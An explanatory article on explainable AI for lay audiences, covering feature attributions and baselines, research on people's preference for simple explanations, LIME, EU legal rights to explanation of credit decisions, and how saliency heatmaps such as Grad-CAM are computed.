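# Simple explanations of AI for non-experts, and the difficulty of explaining statistical differences between outputs

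## What is an explanation of an AI output, and who has to understand it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems. An output can be a diagnosis, a credit score, a label for a photograph or a paragraph of text. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, say an explanation shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, use a broader definition that includes any information that helps a user understand a model's decisions and pass the reasons on to others.

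People needed explanations of AI outputs before the field of explainable AI had a name. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, used rules that people had written by hand, so it could display the rules behind a diagnosis. A trained model contains no such rules. Its developers choose a general form of calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit past examples. A large neural network has billions of these numbers. Anyone with access to them can print out the whole calculation for one input, but it is a very long list of multiplications and additions, none of which corresponds to a reason.

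A model's size is only part of what makes it hard to explain. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compares a traditional credit scorecard with the newer models used alongside it. On the scorecard, a customer who has used 85 percent of the available credit loses the same number of points whether the credit file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent missed payments. A clerk can look up the points in a table. The newer models combine many small decision trees, and the effect of heavy borrowing can depend on payment history, the age of the file and everything else on record. A table of fixed points can't describe such a model, even though every step of its arithmetic can be inspected.

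Researchers therefore often leave the model unchanged and use a second algorithm to probe it from outside. Martens and colleagues find it ironic to respond to one complicated technology by adding another.

### The audiences

*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. By that definition, a system can be explainable to the engineer who built it but not to a customer it turns down.

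Developers want to find faults, so they ask whether the model relies on sensible parts of the input or on an accident of the training data, and they can work with technical answers. Most early methods suited them. Guidotti, Schmid and Longo (2025) write in the preface to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the field first concentrated on measures of feature relevance, which help developers assess their models, and later turned to other users. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found in interviews that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs, which helped them audit models before release. Few organisations showed these explanations to end users or to people affected by the outputs.

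Doctors, loan officers and judges must decide how far to rely on an AI output in a particular case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes their need as appropriate trust, which includes distrust when the system is wrong. A radiologist, for example, would want to know whether a warning of lung disease came from a shadow on the lung or from a hospital's label in the corner of the scan.

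When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person wants to know why, whether the refusal was based on a mistake, and what to change before applying again. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring.

The general public, which has no individual decision to contest, asks how the system works as a whole, how often it makes mistakes, and whether it treats groups of people alike. Regulators and auditors ask many of these questions on the public's behalf, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) adds insurers and advocacy groups. All four want documents they can check, but Martens and colleagues warn that such formal documentation may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

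A non-expert is a person without training in machine learning or statistics, so even a cardiologist or a lawyer can be one. Some classifications blur the distinction between experts and non-experts. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts a scheme with three levels of expertise, the middle of which groups data scientists with domain experts who use machine learning for analysis. A physician who only receives a risk score on a screen has little in common with either group.

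### The effect of one feature

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of failing to repay, and it refuses anyone above 15 percent. The model's output for one applicant is 20 percent, and the applicant asks why.

Each part of the input, such as the length of the loan, the applicant's savings or the record of past repayments, is a feature. In a photograph a feature might be a patch of the picture, and in a text a single word. To measure what one feature contributes, an analyst removes it and sees how the output changes. Most models cannot run with a blank field, so the analyst replaces the feature's value with another, called the baseline. The baseline might be a grey patch in a photograph, a healthy patient's value in a medical record or, at this bank, the typical value among approved applicants.

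If f stands for the model and x for the applicant's data, the effect of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline).

This quantity is the output difference. The applicant asked for 48 months to repay, and approved applicants typically ask for 18. Changing 48 months to 18 and leaving everything else the same lowers the output from 20 to 10 percent, so the output difference for loan length is 10 percentage points. The analyst then restores the 48 months and repeats this for each of the other features.

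| Feature | Applicant's value | Baseline | Output with the baseline in place | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | 18 months | 10% | +10 points |
| Savings | €100 | €2,000 | 17% | +3 points |
| Past repayments | all on time | one late | 24% | −4 points |

The last column is a simple feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. A plus sign marks a feature that raised the estimated risk. The minus sign shows that the clean repayment record lowered it.

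Many better-known methods elaborate on this procedure. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats them as one family of methods that differ mainly in how they remove a feature and how they summarise the effects of removal. Changing one feature at a time is the simplest summary, but it has a known weakness. Sudjianto and Burakov, working with a related measure, describe a credit record with two duplicate indicators of the same missed payment. Removing either one leaves the information in the other, so each scores zero even though the missed payment matters. SHAP values, the most widely used attributions for data in tables, avoid this problem by averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

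Averaging does not settle which baseline to use. Suppose the bank compares the applicant only with approved people who also took long loans, typically of 36 months, and the model outputs 18 percent when the applicant's loan length is changed to 36 months. The difference for loan length then shrinks to 2 points, and savings, at 3 points, become the main reason for the refusal, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

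Sudjianto and Burakov produced this kind of reversal in a simulation of credit records. Their applicant had a recent serious missed payment and had used 53 percent of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the missed payment contributed most to the gap in scores. When the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and had used 27 percent of their credit on average, credit use contributed most. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that there may also be no neutral value to use instead. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heatmap or a ranking should publish the assumptions with it.

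An output difference also describes only the model. The bank's model outputs a lower risk when the loan length is entered as 18 months, but a shorter loan would not necessarily make this applicant more likely to repay. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, and add that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping these questions separate.

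### One result in three forms

The bank can now present its finding in several ways. It can return the application form with the loan-length line shaded deep red, the savings line pale red and the repayment line blue. Similar colouring on a photograph or a text is called a saliency heatmap. It can write, "The length of the loan counted most against you. At 48 months, compared with a typical 18 for approved applicants, it doubled your estimated risk from 10 to 20 percent." Or it can report the increase as a statistic, +0.10 in probability. Many credit models work in log-odds, a different scale for the same chances, where the same increase is +0.81.

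The applicant can see at a glance which line of the coloured form mattered most, but may well see nothing else, because the colours do not show that the risk doubled, that the comparison was with approved applicants, or that another comparison would have put savings first. Two readers can also interpret the same colours differently, and Ras and colleagues caution that this happens even among practitioners, especially when they do not know which method produced the colours.

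The statistic has an exact meaning, but only for a reader who already knows the scale, the baseline and that a plus sign is bad news in this setting. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, discuss a real record much like the invented one, from a set of German loan applications from the 1970s. The applicant requested a 48-month loan, while the average among approved applicants was about 18 months. The paper argues that a lay applicant can't be expected to interpret a SHAP value such as +0.135 or see how the features compare. The study assumes this and did not test it, because it examined the texts that language models wrote from such values, not how people read the values themselves.

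A written explanation can give both the amount and the comparison, as the bank's sentence does, but it has to leave other things out. Someone had to decide that the bank's sentence would omit the savings and the good repayment record.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets two separate requirements for an explanation. It should be meaningful to its intended readers, and it should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. These requirements conflict, because a detailed account may be accurate but hard to follow, while a brief one may be clear but fail to characterise the system fully. The report gives the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends. Unlike the professor's friends,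 a refused applicant with a coloured form usually cannot ask questions.

### Faithful, understood or liked

An explanation needs separate tests for whether it is true to the model, whether readers understand it and whether they like it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead. A common one erases the words that the explanation marks as most important and checks whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language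 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg say the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

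Comprehension is whether readers draw correct conclusions from an explanation, and researchers can test this by asking questions with right and wrong answers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) does this with explanations of credit scores. One question asks whether the rate of on-time payment is the most important factor for all applicants, and the choices include "Cannot tell from this explanation". The chart covers only one applicant, so a reader who answers "yes" has inferred too much from it. Researchers can also ask readers how well they think they understood. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) uses both measures, with two multiple-choice questions on each situation and then a rating of the statement "I understood the information presented in this explanation." Its participants answered after the explanation had left the screen, so their scores reflect memory as well as comprehension.

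Satisfaction is easier to measure but can mislead. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age to start claiming a public pension in a series of made-up cases. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants received a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third received an empty explanation that merely restated the answer, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest saw the correct age without an explanation. All participants then did ten more cases without help.

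In that test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, and those who had read empty ones missed it by 3.1 years, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Participants without explanations missed by 2.9 years, so people learned nothing measurable from the empty explanations. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the computer assistant that supplied them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier chess-puzzle experiment by the same researchers, also found no significant difference in satisfaction between useful and empty explanations.

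In the pension study, the advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain when measured in years, though it did show in the bonuses participants earned for accuracy. The data on participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them did not establish either a difference between the two groups or equality. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, about a pension calculator with known rules, so there was no doubt that the explanations were faithful. An explanation of a trained model could be unfaithful, and a reader who was satisfied with it would be no better able to notice the error.

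## Why do researchers and courts say that explanations should be simple?

Much of the case for simple explanations rests on research into how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and picked out findings that he believed most designers of AI explanations did not know. He argued that designers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

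One finding is that people almost never expect a complete explanation. The causes of any physical event have causes of their own, all the way back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. People choose one or two causes from a list that may be endless, and cognitive biases influence their choice. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), a survey by two computer scientists, lists some of the causes people tend to favour: necessary causes, deliberate actions, recent events and anything abnormal. The refused applicant's 48-month loan is abnormal in this sense, so it is the kind of reason a person would choose too.

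Researchers have also found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. It can leave out everything that does not separate the two. Miller calls the beetle the foil, meaning the alternative the user has in mind. An explanation can fail if it assumes the wrong foil, as Weld and Bansal show with a system that labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. Pointing to the blue colour answers someone who expected a chickadee, but someone who wondered why the label was not "denim trousers" needs to hear about the wings and beak.

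A feature attribution explains an output by comparing it with a baseline, so the choice of baseline affects what it explains. Comparing a refused applicant with typical approved applicants explains why the applicant was refused when most others were approved, but not why a neighbour who asked for an equally long loan was approved.

Miller's finding about statistics poses the most difficulty for anyone who wants to report output differences. People care about truth and likelihood, but a statistical relationship explains less well than a cause, and a generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless a causal explanation comes with it. In the imagined conversation, the user then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider", which describes a regularity without giving a cause.

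An analyst gets an output difference by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone, so the number is not a regularity of that kind. In one family of theories that Miller reviews, a cause is something whose alteration changes the effect. By that definition, the bank's figure is a causal statement, though only about the model. Miller's finding therefore counts much less against telling an applicant that the long loan doubled their estimated risk than against telling them that people with long loans default more often.

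All this evidence comes from people explaining everyday events to other people. Miller argues that it also applies to AI, citing the researchers de Graaf and Malle, who think people see human traits in artificial agents and will expect the same sort of explanation from them as from other people.

### One cause or two

The best-known experiments on simplicity come from Lombrozo (2007), *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*. Students at an elite university read about an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. They learned that one disease always causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one symptom each. When asked to choose the most satisfying explanation with no other information, 96 percent chose the single disease over the pair. That could have been sound reasoning, because if all three diseases are equally common, an alien is more likely to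 have one of them than two.

In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how common each disease was. The single disease always affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, but the frequencies of the other two varied. In one version they affected 268 and 280 aliens. If having one disease does not affect the chance of having the other, the number of aliens with both is

750 × (268/750) × (280/750) ≈ 100,

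so the pair of diseases is twice as likely as the single one. Two thirds of the students still chose the single disease.

| Aliens with the single disease | Expected number with both other diseases | Students choosing the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% |

Only 18 students saw each version, so the rise from 61 to 67 percent could easily be chance. Overall, students clearly responded to the frequencies, but most chose the pair only when it was far more likely.

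Lombrozo described this with a rule from probability theory that multiplies the odds of an explanation before the evidence is seen by the strength of the evidence. As a group, the students behaved as if a single cause were initially about four times as likely as two causes. When the frequencies favoured the pair of diseases by two to one, the rule gives 4 × 1/2 = 2, or odds of two to one for the single disease, which matches the 67 percent of students who chose it. The factor of four is an estimate, and values from 2.3 to 6 also fit the data.

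Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the bias. Sixty-nine percent of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, but they were not reliably more likely than the others to choose the pair.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students watched screens of aliens, some of which tested positive for a disease, instead of reading how common each disease was. They then estimated the frequencies themselves. About 7 percent of the aliens had the single disease. In the version where the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the pair estimated 8 percent on average, and students who chose the single disease estimated 19 percent. In the version where the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 10 and 29 percent. The second gap alone could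 be due to chance, because the estimates varied widely, but the two versions together gave strong evidence of a difference. Lombrozo concluded that students who chose the single disease had probably inflated its frequency to fit an explanation they had already accepted.

The last experiment limits the use of this preference as an argument for leaving numbers out. Lombrozo repeated the version in which 73 aliens would have both diseases, but told students that number directly. Only 17 percent chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent before. When other students were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without being given the number, 46 percent chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61 percent. So the students would accept a more complicated explanation once someone had done the multiplication for them. This is a reason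 to calculate the relevant figure in advance and include it in an AI explanation.

### A penalty for complexity

Engineers can build a preference for simplicity into the calculation of an explanation. The standard example is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a much simpler model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of features, and the weights become the feature attribution.

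LIME selects the simple model g that makes the following total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the original model and x is the input to explain. The developer chooses the family of candidates for g, such as all weighted sums of words. The term πₓ weights each altered copy by how closely it resembles x, so a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with most of its words gone.

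L is the error of the simple model. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the outputs of f and g and multiplies the result by the copy's weight. It then adds these up. A small L means g imitates f well for inputs similar to x.

Ω (omega) is the penalty for complexity. It can be the number of features with nonzero weights in a weighted sum, or the depth of a decision tree. Without this penalty, long explanations would nearly always be chosen, because a weighted sum with an extra feature can fit the same outputs at least as well as one without it.

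Invented figures for the bank show the effect of the penalty. They list the error L for simple models with one, two and three features, then the total when each feature adds a penalty of 2 or 6.

| Features in the simple model | Error L | Total, penalty of 2 per feature | Total, penalty of 6 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 9 | 11 | **15** |
| Loan length, past repayments | 4 | **8** | 16 |
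| Loan length, past repayments, savings | 3 | 9 | 21 |

With the lower penalty, the explanation given to the applicant includes the loan length and the good repayment record. Raising the penalty leaves only the loan length, and the explanation then matches the bank's model less closely.

In their experiments, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used a blunter version of the penalty, which ruled out any explanation with more than K features. They noted that K could be as large as the user could handle, but the formula does not measure what a user can handle, so the developer has to choose K. L compares the explanation with the model's actual outputs, whereas Ω only counts features, on the assumption that people understand short lists better.

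A developer can avoid this trade-off between length and error by using a model that is simple in the first place. Weld and Bansal describe one that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die. It adds up 56 contributions, each from a single feature or a pair of features, and a doctor can look at a graph of each one. The graph for asthma showed that a history of the disease lowered the predicted risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had probably received fast, intensive treatment. A doctor who saw the graph could correct the model by setting asthma's contribution to zero.

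Even this kind of model becomes overwhelming with too many features, and for some tasks a complex model performs better. Weld and Bansal ask how a user could know that an explanation has not left out something important when it only approximates a complex model. They propose interactive explanations, which would start short and let users ask for more detail until they were satisfied.

### Information that lets a person object

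The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Whoever makes the decision must provide this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The law's introductory text adds that visualisation may help where appropriate. Legal scholars disagreed for years over whether these provisions together created a right to an explanation.

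The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had been made, the company gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it cited trade secrets as a reason for not telling her more.

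An Austrian court asked an expert what a company should disclose to a customer about her score. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

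The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company cannot meet its duty to explain an automated decision merely by sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court reasoned that the GDPR entitles people to contest a fully automated decision, and they cannot do so effectively if they do not understand the reasons for it.

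The Court required more than simplicity. It compared translations of the GDPR and found that the word "meaningful" emphasises usefulness or relevance in some, importance in others, and can also refer to intelligibility in English and German. It treated these senses as complementary. The explanation must also cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a clear but unfaithful explanation would fail. In this case, it had to include why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable result the customer had received.

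The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The hypothetical bank could explain this output difference in plain words: "If you had asked for 18 months instead of 48, your estimated risk would have been 10 percent instead of 20, and we would have approved the loan."

The word "result" could mean the score or the decision. Raising the applicant's savings from €100 to €2,000 lowers the estimated risk to 17 percent, but the bank would still refuse the applicant because its limit is 15 percent. The bank would have to say which it meant, because an applicant told only that higher savings would have "improved the result" might save for a year and be turned down again.

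The suggestion has limited legal force, because the Court said only that the Austrian court "could" find such information sufficient. The judgment contains no evidence about how people read such statements. The Court relied on the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR and on official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to give their reasons.

A psychology experiment described by Miller offers some indirect support. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes followed the path the ball would have taken, so they could evidently imagine a "what if" case without being taught how. But a credit score has no visible path to follow, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily people can do the same with a loan application.

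Weld and Bansal set a stricter standard than the Court. They consider a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing a feature will change its output. From the bank's sentence, the applicant learns the effect of one such change but cannot predict what would happen with a 30-month loan, or with a 30-month loan and higher savings.

Langenbucher and Bauer argue in *Explaining Credit Scores* that a scoring company with sole access to its model can pick the what-if examples that make its decisions look best, and outsiders will struggle to notice. Suppose the bank's model also used postcodes. A letter about the length of the loan would be true and easy to read, but it would give the applicant no reason to ask about the postcode. Langenbucher and Bauer also object that withholding the formula prevents independent experts from turning it into something consumers can use.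 They want a neutral body, probably a public one, to examine models and write standard explanations.

The judgment provides part of this by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. But this review happens case by case, after a dispute has begun, and the authority has no duty to write a better explanation.

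Other legal systems require different amounts of detail. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons, and according to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. That limit works much like K in LIME. French law requires more detail from public bodies. If a citizen asks, they must disclose which parameters an algorithm used in an administrative decision and, where appropriate, how much weight each one had.

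### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. People are entitled to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but not to critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

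Article 86 can cover a decision made by a human, as long as the decision was based on the system's output. In this respect it is wider than the GDPR's right, since a bank whose loan officer reviews each score before deciding may fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions.

Under the text of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act shortly before that date but kept the general date of application, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amended list of exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not include Article 86.

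It is less certain whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant refused credit could argue that Article 86 already applies because Annex III lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that none of its systems counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act does not expressly settle this.

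If a high-risk system was in use before the classification rules apply, the Act covers its operators only once its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. A bank that kept its current scoring model largely unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

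### Does a preference for simplicity help people understand?

The students in Lombrozo's experiments chose the explanation they found most satisfying, which doesn't show that they would have learned more from it. The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues already showed that people's satisfaction with an explanation can be a poor measure of how much they learn from it. The memory errors in Lombrozo's third experiment are more worrying, because people who accepted the simple explanation remembered the facts less accurately than people who rejected it.

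Weld and Bansal point out that if people prefer one cause to two even when two are more likely, a system could win their agreement by presenting a simple, plausible but improbable reason. They ask whether an explanation should persuade people to accept the computer's conclusion or teach them what is most likely true, and whether it should exploit human limitations or protect people from them. They also cite the psychologist Koehler, who found that merely presenting an explanation for a statement makes people think the statement is more likely to be true. A bank could therefore make a mistaken refusal more convincing by giving a reason for it.

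For decisions that the GDPR covers, the purpose of an explanation is to let people contest the decision. An explanation therefore fails if it leads them to drop a justified objection, even if they like the explanation. A designer who takes that purpose seriously would guard against the errors that people's preference for single causes can produce, for example by stating the second-largest reason whenever it is nearly as large as the first.

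The preference for simple explanations also depends on the situation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They favoured the simple one most strongly when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when they chose between one cause and two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed with a third arrangement of causes. A loan refusal is a single effect of several features acting together, so the alien experiments may overstate how strongly refused applicants prefer a single reason. A 2023 eye-tracking experiment also found that users do not necessarily prefer simple explanations.

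"Simple" also means something different in each of these arguments. Lombrozo counted causes, LIME counts features, and the GDPR requires concise information in plain language. An explanation can be simple by one measure and complex by another. A heatmap of a photograph may assign a value to each of several thousand pixels, which makes it very complex by LIME's measure, but a viewer can look it over in a second. The statement "loan length: +0.81 log-odds" is short and names only one feature, but most applicants could not use it.

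## How does a heatmap turn a calculation into a picture of importance?

A heatmap starts as a set of feature attribution scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls these scores an attribution map when they are laid out like the input, with each pixel's score in that pixel's place. For text, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues call the coloured version "sentence highlighting" in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021).

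Developers make choices both when they calculate the scores and when they turn them into colours, and readers usually see only the finished picture.

### Covering part of the picture

The most direct way to get a score is to hide part of the image and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball".

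The score of a region r is the output difference from the bank example, with the grey square as the baseline:

p(x) − p(x with region r covered),

where x is the original image and p is the probability that the model gives to the chosen label. If covering the dog's face lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.30, the face scores 0.50.

Some versions use the relative drop instead. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the formula as 1 − p(covered)/p(x). Falls from 0.80 to 0.30 and from 0.40 to 0.15 both score 0.625, although the first is twice as large in percentage points.

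Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, but it is slow. A square 16 pixels wide has 196 separate positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each position requires another run of the model. The developer also has to choose the size of the square. A small one may hide too little of the face to change the output, while a large one cannot show which part of the face mattered.

### Gradients

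A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated it for every pixel at once with backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards through the network from the output and that developers also use in training. Their formula for the score of one pixel is

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|.

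S is the model's score for the chosen label, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. I(i, j, c) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j in colour channel c, which is red, green or blue. The fraction ∂S/∂I(i, j, c) is the gradient, which is how much S changes per unit of change in that brightness. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, and "max" keeps the largest of the three results. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the result for that pixel is 0.7.

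Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes. A model may already be so certain of its label that brightening the dog's face a little has no effect, even though hiding the face would change the label. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls this saturation and lists several methods that try to avoid it by estimating the effect of larger changes.

Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image into a version that a person could not tell from the original, and found that the gradients for a single pixel varied considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, calculates a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. The averaged maps looked cleaner and followed the objects more closely, but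 the researchers judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with, and a cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses gradients for larger patterns instead of single pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The last convolutional layers respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and preserve their rough location.

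Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

y is the model's score for the chosen label, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The two Σ signs add up the gradients of all the cells, and dividing by Z gives their average. A positive αₖ means the score for the label rises when pattern k becomes stronger.

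The method then combines the feature maps into one:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell. ReLU replaces every negative total with zero.

A made-up network with only two patterns and four cells illustrates the calculation for the label "dog". One pattern resembles fur and has a weight of 0.5. The other resembles grass and has a weight of −0.4.

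| Cell | Fur | Grass | Weighted total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The bottom cells count against "dog", but the finished map shows them as if they had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues left out the negative values because they wanted to show only the evidence for a label, and negative areas probably belong to other objects. Without ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object.

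In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so a developer has to enlarge it to cover the photograph. The smooth edges of a Grad-CAM patch come from this enlargement, not from measurements of individual pixels. The researchers found that Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computation.

The methods produce recognisably different pictures. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) describe how Grad-CAM shows areas of warm and cold colour, LIME highlights separate sections, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, makes edges stand out.

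### From scores to colours

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a common procedure for displaying scores. The procedure removes the minus signs, adds up each pixel's three colour channels, and lowers any score above the 99th percentile to that value, which 99 percent of scores do not exceed. It then divides the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1.

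Smilkov and colleagues explain why it helps to cap the gradients and drop their minus signs. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and without a cap the map can come out almost entirely black. The signs can distract because brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a white background lowers it, even though the ball matters in both pictures. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for varied photographs. In the dataset of handwritten digits they used, however, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the label.

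Some methods also multiply each score by the pixel's own value, which makes the map look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues point out that part of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. If the software stores black as zero, a black ball cannot show up on the map, however much the model relied on it.

The last step assigns a colour to each number and lays the coloured map over the image. The code in Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* uses a colour scale called "jet", which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red. The code also makes the coloured layer partly transparent.

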